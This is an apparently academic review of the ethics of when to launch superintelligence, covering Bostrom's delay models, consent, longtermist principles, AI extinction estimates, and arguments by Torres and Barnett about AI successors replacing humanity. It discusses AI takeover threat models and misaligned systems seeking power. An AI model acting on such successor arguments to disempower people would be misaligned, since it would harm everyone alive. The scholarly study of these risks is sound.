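The best delay is short when research is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and it can also be short when research is slow, because waiting achieves little. It is long when the risk is very high and research makes slow but real progress. With a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years. If a 99% risk never falls, it is best never to launch.

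### Discounting, better lives and caution

The 1,400 years matter less to someone who cares more about the near future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which economists would consider ordinary, they are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18. If the choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom then assumes that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as one before it, which raises the limit to 72%. Finally, he considers that extra years may be worth less to people who already have many. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. With a degree of caution taken from health economics studies, the limit is about 61%.

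The best delays change less than these limits do. Here they are for a risk that falls by 10% a year, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
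| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay before launching advanced AI. If life after the launch is longer but no better than now, a higher rate favors waiting longer, because most of the benefit lies in distant centuries. If life becomes much better, a higher rate favors launching sooner. For example, if life becomes twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

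Even the cautious version is not very cautious by ordinary standards. Someone who thinks that no number of extra years could make their future worth more than twice their remaining 40 years would never accept a risk above 50%, and many people would set their limit far lower. Bostrom's figures come from studies of choices about normal lifespans, and it is uncertain whether they apply to a choice involving 1,400 years.

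### A pause at the end

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test that system and use it in their research. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system arrives in five years, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause before deployment is 9 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 5 years if it is 95%.

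When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the first stage, the best plan is often to reach that capability sooner and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 50% risk in this scenario, the ideal would be to have the system immediately and deploy it after 1.3 years, which is 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

The case for haste is weaker if something other than superintelligence lowers the death rate. Suppose that new treatments lower mortality to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system exists, without anyone deploying it. If the risk today is 80%, the best pause in the same scenario grows from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models safety research in great detail. The complaint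 is fair, since most of his tables assume that only superintelligence can extend our lives by much. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said that it has been slow so far.

He also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this version, researchers test it repeatedly, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk of catastrophe. The best policy is to deploy early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%, but in some other scenarios it shortens the pause. These results assume that the people in charge would act on a bad test result.

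### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom wrote on the forum that he would not, all things considered, endorse the view that only existing people count, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories. He set aside an analysis that includes future generations and said he might never write it. He also left out what he called arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds.

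He adds that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves. Nobody can just choose a launch date, and an attempt to pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, drive research to less scrupulous countries, or exempt military projects. If hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterward could be dangerously abrupt. A pause could also turn into a permanent ban. He is less worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

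Bostrom's wording does not always reflect these caveats. One commenter objected that he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if we ignore future generations. Bostrom pointed out in reply that the title mentions existing people, but a reader who remembers only the analogy will take away a much stronger claim than the models support.

### A risk to everyone, or certain death for most

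In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Another commenter illustrates what this implies with a lottery that gives 3% of people, chosen at random, 1,400 more years of life by killing the other 97%. Everyone's life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% risk that all of us die. Almost anyone would find the lottery monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the shared risk is worse, because the survivors of the lottery could have descendants.

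Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the declining value of extra years, so he moved on to more complicated models. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead.

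Both points are reasons to think the lottery is worse than the shared risk. The second is the ex post concern that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raised about medicines. But neither makes the shared risk acceptable, and the commenter noted that the same comparison applies to the later models with smaller percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the timing model the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%. Another 40 years of research would reduce it to about 4%, but 63% of the people alive at the earlier date would die in the meantime. For someone who counts only living people's years of life, those deaths outweigh the extra safety. Anyone who also cares whether humanity continues may well disagree.

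### Old and young

The averages hide a conflict between people of different ages. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. For the average person, with 40 years left, the best delay is 9.4 years. If we put other life expectancies into Bostrom's formula, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. (This assumes that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant, which is unrealistic for the young.)

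Bostrom recognizes this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

That argument depends on who counts as worse off. If living past about seventy adds little to a life, the old have already had most of what life offers, while the young could lose a great deal in a failed launch. Priority for the worse off would then favour waiting. Bostrom calls the idea that later years add little the "full cup" view and rejects it. He suspects it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds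 would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

An old person may still prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom answers that young people also have parents and grandparents who can't wait, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. This seems right for living relatives, but many people also care about grandchildren who haven't been born yet.

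### Wanting humanity to continue

Several commenters thought that Bostrom had left out much of what living people want, including for the world to continue after they die. One imagined asking politicians about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily, and expected them to call it a catastrophe. This case is very close to Glover's pill. Another commenter doubted that people care strongly about the world continuing, citing falling birth rates and the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad unless prompted.

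Bostrom agreed that people have preferences about humanity's survival, but said that these belong in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" is a less inaccurate description of what governments do than benefiting all possible future people equally. That may be true, but the commenters claimed that living people care a good deal about humanity's survival, which doesn't depend on governments being impartial between present and future people. An analysis that counts only the interests of living people should still include that concern.

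Even moderate concern for future generations allows a much longer delay. One commenter reran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for purely self-interested people is 8 months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. Those willing to make the sacrifice could wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. However, around a quarter of the people alive today would die before the launch, so most of the sacrifice would fall on the old.

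### Who should decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend our lives, but thinks Bostrom has neglected consent. He says that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes "the most momentous action ever". He calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist.

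Häggström suspects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. He offers no survey to support this. Someone could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but he rejects that as paternalism, at least when the risk of killing everyone is 95%. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later, given that powerful people such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, might use it to justify developing AI faster.

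Bostrom had answered a similar objection on the forum. He wrote that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, but we can still analyse the options to help the patient choose. He said we can do the same for AI, whoever ought to decide. He added that the outcome will probably depend on processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it may be more useful to ask how various people should try to influence those processes.

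This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fails because a surgeon operates on one patient who can refuse, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who want to wait. The conflict between old and young makes the problem worse, since no launch date is best for everybody. A vote would not fully solve it either, because if the majority chose to wait, some people who would rather have taken the risk would die waiting. Most people think that imposing a new danger on someone needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them, and Häggström's demand for consent is most convincing to those who share that view.

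### Economists on growth and safety

Several economists have studied similar choices, and some reach much more cautious conclusions. In a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should use the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner can tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

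An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6 units, and unlimited wealth could raise that to only 7. If AI makes people rich but doesn't help them live longer, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If additional consumption loses value more slowly, so that becoming fifty times richer raises a year's value to 9.9 units, the limit is 39%. If AI also doubles people's remaining years, the two limits become 57% and 70%.

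Jones argued in 2016 that safety is a kind of luxury good. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them, while another year of life remains valuable. Depending on how fast the value of additional consumption declines, a society may do best to limit growth or to direct innovation towards saving lives.

In later work, Jones finds that spending large sums to reduce the existential risk from AI can be justified even if we give future generations no weight. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use for road safety and pollution would support spending far more on preventing catastrophes in general than governments do now. Longtermists might want to spend even more, but they can justify a large increase without appealing to longtermism.

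If people would pay $10,000 each to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, preventing one death is worth $10 million to them. In a country of 330 million people, reducing the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point saves 330,000 lives in expectation. This is worth $3.3 trillion to the people living there, without counting any benefit to future people or people in other countries. A programme that achieved it for $300 billion would therefore easily pass a cost-benefit test.

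### Similar premises, different advice

Bostrom recommends reaching advanced AI quickly, while Shulman and Thornley recommend spending much more on preventing catastrophes. These recommendations are compatible because one concerns time and the other money. In Bostrom's simple model, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. If people had only 40 years left to live, it would add less than half a year. The more superintelligence could do for living people, the more they should be willing to pay to make it safe. But a delay would also deprive them of more, because more of them would die before they could benefit.

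The harm from a delay depends on what we expect superintelligence to achieve. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to three possibilities, without discounting. The last column shows how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, if the risk is now 10%.

| What success brings | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
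| 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 60 more years instead of 40 | 33% | 0.6 points |
| Unlimited wealth but no extra years | 14% | 0.1 points |

All three rows count the same people and weight them equally. Someone who expects superintelligence to make us rich but not to extend our lives should accept a year's delay for a small gain in safety, while someone who expects it to cure ageing should demand a gain about twenty times as large. On a person-affecting view, whether to hurry therefore depends largely on predictions about medicine and on how much progress safety research can make in a year.

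## Which of the results carry over to AI extinction risk

If future people count too, the decision about when to launch superintelligence resembles the choices in Wilkinson's proofs, in that one option would benefit people alive now and the other gives a better chance of a good future. Wilkinson's example of an extinction risk is a pandemic, so the comparison with AI below is original analysis, except for claims credited to particular authors.

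| | Wilkinson's cases | The choice about AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Gain for certain if we favour them | May gain centuries of life or die, whichever option we choose |
| Effect on the chance of a good future | At most 1 in 1,000 | Perhaps several percentage points |
| If things go badly | Later people have okay lives | No humans come after us |
| Who lives in the future | Different people if we succeed | Different people depending on the launch date, and none if the launch kills everyone |

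### A gamble on both sides

In-Principle Longtermism compares a gamble on the future with a sure gain for everyone alive, but advanced AI offers no sure gain. A critic who objects to gambling on the far future because they dislike risk in general should also worry about launching an AI that might kill everyone.

In the proofs that don't involve risk, one outcome is better for present people and the other has happier future people. With AI, a successful launch is good for both groups and a fatal one is terrible for both. Their interests conflict only because present people die while safety research goes on. We therefore learn little about AI from comparing Great Present with Great Future, and the results about risk matter much more.

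### How much a policy could change the risk

Wilkinson's limit of 1 in 1,000 suits a person who makes a modest donation. A government or a leading AI company might change the risk by far more, because many experts think the risk is large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10 to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

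Surveys tend to produce lower estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers reports a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts were comparing scenarios, not policies, but if policy can affect the speed of progress, it may change the risk by a percentage point or more.

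In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives a much wider range, from a 7% risk of AI takeover if institutions strongly support safety work to 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. A takeover could leave people alive, so the risk of extinction would be lower.

Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, and some philosophers doubt the arguments behind them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, because power is useful for most goals. He replies that money is useful for many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support the high estimates, one would have to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little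 about us, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this. If he is right, there may be far less risk for a policy to remove.

Suppose some programme would reduce the risk by five percentage points. That is 50 times Wilkinson's limit of 1 in 1,000, so someone who ignores chances below that limit can't ignore this one. His argument moves in steps from a certain good future to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one, passing 5% on the way. A critic could reject the steps below 1%, and so reject In-Principle Longtermism, but still support the programme. However, a donor who pays for one fifty-thousandth of the programme changes the risk by only one in a million, so the problems with tiny probabilities apply to that donor's decision.

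Timidity, the view that no benefit can make up for a slight drop in the chance of a good outcome, can even favour waiting. An early launch gives up some chance of survival in return for a larger benefit to people now alive.

### Launching now or in ten years

The figures in this example are invented. We can launch superintelligence now, with a 20% risk that it kills everyone, or in ten years, with a 15% risk. As in Bostrom's model, people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and live another 1,400 years on average if it succeeds.

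If we launch now, people alive today can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. If we wait, about 22% of them will die before the launch, and their average is

8.8 + 0.779 × 0.85 × 1,400 ≈ 936 years.

The 8.8 is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch, and 0.779 is their chance of surviving until then. Waiting therefore lowers their life expectancy by about 184 years each. Even if ten years of research removed the risk completely, waiting would still lower it, to about 1,099 years, because their 22% chance of dying during the wait is higher than the 20% chance of dying in the launch.

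For 8 billion people, a loss of 184 years each comes to about 1.5 trillion years of life. On the other side, waiting raises the chance that humanity has a future from 80% to 85%. If survival would bring *N* future lives of 80 years each, this is worth 0.05 × 80 × *N*, or 4*N* years. On the total view, waiting is therefore better if *N* is more than about 370 billion. (This treats every year of life as equally valuable. It also assumes that the future is equally large and good on either date, and that nothing else wipes us out in the meantime.)

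Some of the forecasts of future population that Thorstad discussed are above that number, and others are below it. If only 30 billion more people will ever be born and they live for 80 years, even a total utilitarian should launch now. But it is odd to assume that future people live for 80 years when the survivors of a successful launch live for 1,400. If future people also live for 1,400 years, about 21 billion of them are enough to justify waiting, so 30 billion would be more than enough.

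With MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion future people at 80 years each, reducing the risk by about one in two million would justify a ten-year delay. A total utilitarian who expects such a future can't avoid the debate about tiny probabilities, even if the actual reduction might be five percentage points. Their view also implies that we should accept nearly two billion deaths for a reduction far too small to measure.

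### Which principles still apply

Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto does not rank the options here, because the launch date affects who will be born, and if the launch is fatal, nobody will be born afterward.

Neither option is better in advance for everyone, even if we apply the principle only to the people alive now, who exist on either option. A healthy 20-year-old, who has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, does better if we wait, with an expected 1,192 or so years of life compared with about 1,120 if we launch now. A person with ten years left can expect only about 444 years if we wait, and does better if we launch now.

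Stochastic Dominance alone doesn't rank launching now against waiting either. Launching now gives a better chance of the best outcome, in which nearly everyone alive lives for centuries, while waiting gives a better chance that humanity survives at all. Adding Prospect Separability lets us rank them, as it did for the sure unit and the gamble. If waiting has the higher expected total, it stochastically dominates launching now once we add to both options the same unaffected background value, with a wide enough probability distribution. Prospect Separability then implies that waiting is better without the background too.

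This is the only argument about risk that carries over to someone who hasn't already decided that a great future is better than none. If a critic accepts its other premises, including that enough good lives can outweigh any finite loss, then some number of sufficiently good future lives justifies the ten-year wait. The principles don't imply that this number is 370 billion, because they leave open how much each life is worth.

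### Neutral lives and the ten-year wait

A person who gives future lives no value should prefer to launch now, since the people alive today would each lose 184 years by waiting and gain nothing. But neutrality usually means that adding lives makes outcomes incomparable, and then the verdict depends on how many lives are at stake.

We can measure well-being in years and subtract a critical level *q* from each life. The people alive now exist under both options, so subtracting *q* from their lives doesn't affect the comparison. Each future life of 80 years contributes 80 − *q*.

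| View | 100 billion future lives | 500 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| Total view | Launch now | Wait | Wait |
| Critical range from 0 to 40 | Launch now | Incomparable | Wait |
| Critical range from 0 to 100 | Launch now | Incomparable | Incomparable |

With a range from 0 to 40, waiting is better once survival would bring more than about 740 billion lives. With a range that goes up to 100, an ordinary future life falls entirely within the range, so no number of such lives can make waiting better. A defender of neutrality can't get a stronger result than this without ignoring future lives altogether. It still doesn't justify launching now when the future is large, because launching now and waiting are then incomparable, even though people alive today would lose 1.5 trillion years of life by waiting.

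The wide range has a worse consequence for policies that require no sacrifice. Suppose engineers find a free way to reduce the risk from 20% to 19% without delaying the launch. Everyone alive gains 14 years in expectation. Yet if survival would bring more than 560 billion people with lives of 80 years, the reduction isn't better on this view, because when *q* is 100, the added chance that those people will exist counts against it by more than the gain to people alive now. Few critics of longtermism would want to deny that a free safety measure like this makes things better.

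### If AI systems can have well-being

An asteroid that killed every human would leave nobody to build another civilization, but a superintelligence that did so would presumably survive and might build a great deal. If AI systems can have good or bad lives, the future could still contain such lives after humans go extinct.

Wilkinson allows "people" in his principles to include a much larger class of beings whose interests matter morally (moral patients). On that reading, Anonymity makes species as irrelevant as names, so if an AI system takes Frank's place and has the same well-being, the outcome is equally good. One could limit Anonymity to humans, but it would be hard to explain why being human is a reason to favour Alice over an equally happy machine if being Alice is no reason to favour her over Bob. Anonymity doesn't settle whether any machine has well-being.

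The answer could reverse the conclusion of the ten-year example. Let *k* be the expected value of the future AI systems would have after killing us, divided by the value of the future we would have if we survived. On the total view, the benefit of waiting is then 4*N* × (1 − *k*) years instead of 4*N*.

| Expected value of the AI future | Future lives needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| As bad as the human future is good | 184 billion |
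| None | 370 billion |
| Half as good | 740 billion |
| Nine-tenths as good | 3.7 trillion |
| Equally good | No number is enough |

If there is a 50% chance that the successors feel nothing and a 50% chance that their future is as good as ours would have been, *k* is one half. The threshold then only doubles, which hardly matters to someone who expects quadrillions of future lives. But if the successors' future would be as valuable as ours, the comparison depends only on the interests of people alive now, which favour launching now.

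Critical levels raise a further problem, because we would need to know how many lives AI systems have. Suppose a system has a total well-being of 5,000, spread equally over a thousand running copies. With a critical level of 4, the system adds 4,996 in value if the copies share one life, but only 1,000 if each has its own. If the same well-being is spread over two thousand separate lives, it adds −3,000. On the total view, it adds 5,000 in every case. Thornley's example of a machine that blends Emile with Leah was far-fetched, but people routinely run many copies of a program.

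Protecting ourselves may also conflict with giving AI systems good lives. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that making very capable systems inherently subordinate to humans would substantially reduce their chance of flourishing, at least according to virtue ethics and several other traditions. Giving them a virtuous character of their own might be better for them, but according to the paper, such systems would be a serious risk to humanity. If most minds in a future under human control were subordinate AI systems with poor lives, that future would be worth less than its size suggests, and *k* would be higher.

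### Torres's three positions

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will, but people disagree about whether the condition also matters.

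On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths that bring it about. On a further-loss view, the state of being extinct is an additional loss, perhaps a far greater one. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most of them oppose killing anyone to achieve it.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, using good philosophical arguments and no coercion. A comparison with a violent extinction shows how the positions come apart:

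| | AI persuades everyone not to have children | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Not bad | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss view | Very bad | Terrible for those reasons, and also for what is lost afterwards |
| Pro-extinctionism | Good | Terrible while it happens, but an improvement once nobody is left |

Torres mostly holds an equivalence view but still wants to prevent extinction, because the deaths of eight billion people would be worse than anyone can imagine. People who knew that humanity was ending might also suffer in ways that victims of other disasters don't, since nobody could comfort them with the thought that life would go on. Torres doubts that superintelligence will kill us and discusses the scenario only to examine its ethics.

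An equivalence view doesn't automatically favour caution about AI, though, because it also counts the deaths during a delay. In the ten-year example, 22% of living people die during the wait, which reduces the chance that everyone dies by five percentage points. An equivalence theorist could still object to the early launch, as Häggström does, because people haven't consented to the risk. Torres mentions a version of the view that could accommodate this objection, based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

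Further-loss views are hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what would be lost if AI successors replaced humanity. Torres lists many candidates besides happy lives, including art, unfinished science, moral agency and the memory of the dead. AI successors might preserve only some of these. For example, a civilization of machines that felt nothing could complete physics but would contain no well-being.

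Some further-loss theorists define "humanity" so broadly that AI could belong to it. Bostrom has used the word for Earth-originating intelligent life. MacAskill and Greaves include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On such definitions, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". Torres points out that two people may agree that we should prevent human extinction but disagree about whether machines should replace us. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of AI succeeding humanity has gradually gained support, although some supporters explicitly oppose destroying anyone.

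### Vilaça's reply

*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) criticizes Torres for claiming a gap in the literature without reviewing it. Vilaça found 259 results on Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" together, and he objects that Torres doesn't explain why none of them provides such a framework. He also objects that Torres relies on two texts by Bostrom to present transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology.

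Vilaça's second complaint is that Torres relies on imagined scenarios. In earlier work with Nicholas Agar, Vilaça warned against "charismatic" threats, which are so vivid that they distract us from other dangers. People can only worry about so much, and Agar and Vilaça want them to divide their attention according to the evidence. This is sensible advice about priorities, but it has less force against Torres's question. We can ask whether extinction by AI would be bad without knowing how likely it is, just as Glover could ask about a pill that nobody has invented.

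Vilaça also defends a paper he wrote with Andrea Lavazza, which Torres associates with "digital eugenics". Lavazza and Vilaça argued that if human extinction were imminent and unavoidable, it would be better to think about creating silicon-based successors, which could preserve some of what is valuable about us, than to do nothing. As Vilaça says, this doesn't amount to wanting machines to replace us.

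The last-resort case also avoids the trade-off in the ten-year example, because humans die out whatever anyone does. If the successors would have good enough lives, creating them is better than not creating them on an additive view that gives such lives positive value. Someone who is neutral about adding happy beings needs another reason to create them, such as the survival of human knowledge and art. Neither argument is a reason to hasten our extinction.

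### Does the case for delay depend on favouring humans?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses the possibility of AI successors to challenge the usual argument for delay. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argued that a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to think work on aligning AI with human goals is beneficial, because alignment may determine who controls the future without making that future any better. He conceded that the work would clearly be valuable if it made future minds more likely to be conscious, but said people should prove this rather than assume it.

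Barnett has since applied the point to delaying AI. Longtermists often say that even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a long delay because so many future lives depend on it. He replies that this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI, which could go on to fill the universe with minds of its own. Killing everyone would still be a moral disaster for the people killed, but he thinks the same concern for living people gives us a reason to develop AI faster, unless the risk is high. He concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

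Barnett compares two scenarios to show how little most people care about the species as such. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred more years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens colonize the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. He expects most people to choose the aliens. They probably would, but the living also fare far better in that scenario. Isolating the preference for humans would require giving the living the same hundred years in both scenarios and changing only who comes afterwards, and many people might then choose the humans.

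Barnett is right that human extinction caused by AI wouldn't necessarily leave the future empty, and anyone who accepts Anonymity and thinks AI systems may have well-being has to take *k* into account. His conclusion requires *k* to be close to 1, however, and there are several reasons to expect it to be lower. The simplest is that the AI successors may not be conscious. A participant in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives another reason, expecting nearly all the value in the future to come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and very little from ordinary economic activity. In that case, the value of a civilization of conscious machines would depend far more on what its members wanted than on how many there were, and even a vast one could contain only a tiny fraction of the well-being it might have had.

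Other critics say we share many values with the next generation of humans but have no reason to expect to share them with AI. Barnett answers that these critics assume from the start that the future should be judged by human standards. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. He adds that the AI systems that replace us would not have random goals, since people would have trained them on human data. But a utilitarian can set human values aside and ask only whether these systems would care about well-being. If they wouldn't, the future is likely to be worse by a standard that favours no species.

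Barnett thinks that, with so little evidence, we should suspend judgement about whether an AI civilization would be better or worse than ours. For someone who must choose a launch date, suspending judgement isn't the same as assuming the two are equally good. If the AI future has an even chance of being worthless or as good as ours, waiting has a large expected benefit. The benefit disappears only if the chance of a better AI future is high enough to make up for the chance of a worse one.

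Waiting also leaves more options open. If people survive, they can learn more about which AI systems can feel anything, and then still create ones with good lives or eventually hand the world over to them. If a misaligned system kills everyone first, the future depends on whatever goals it happened to acquire. This argument doesn't require a preference for humans, but it assumes that people would use the extra time well. Barnett would want evidence for that, because waiting would do definite harm. In the ten-year example, nearly 1.8 billion people now alive would die before the launch.
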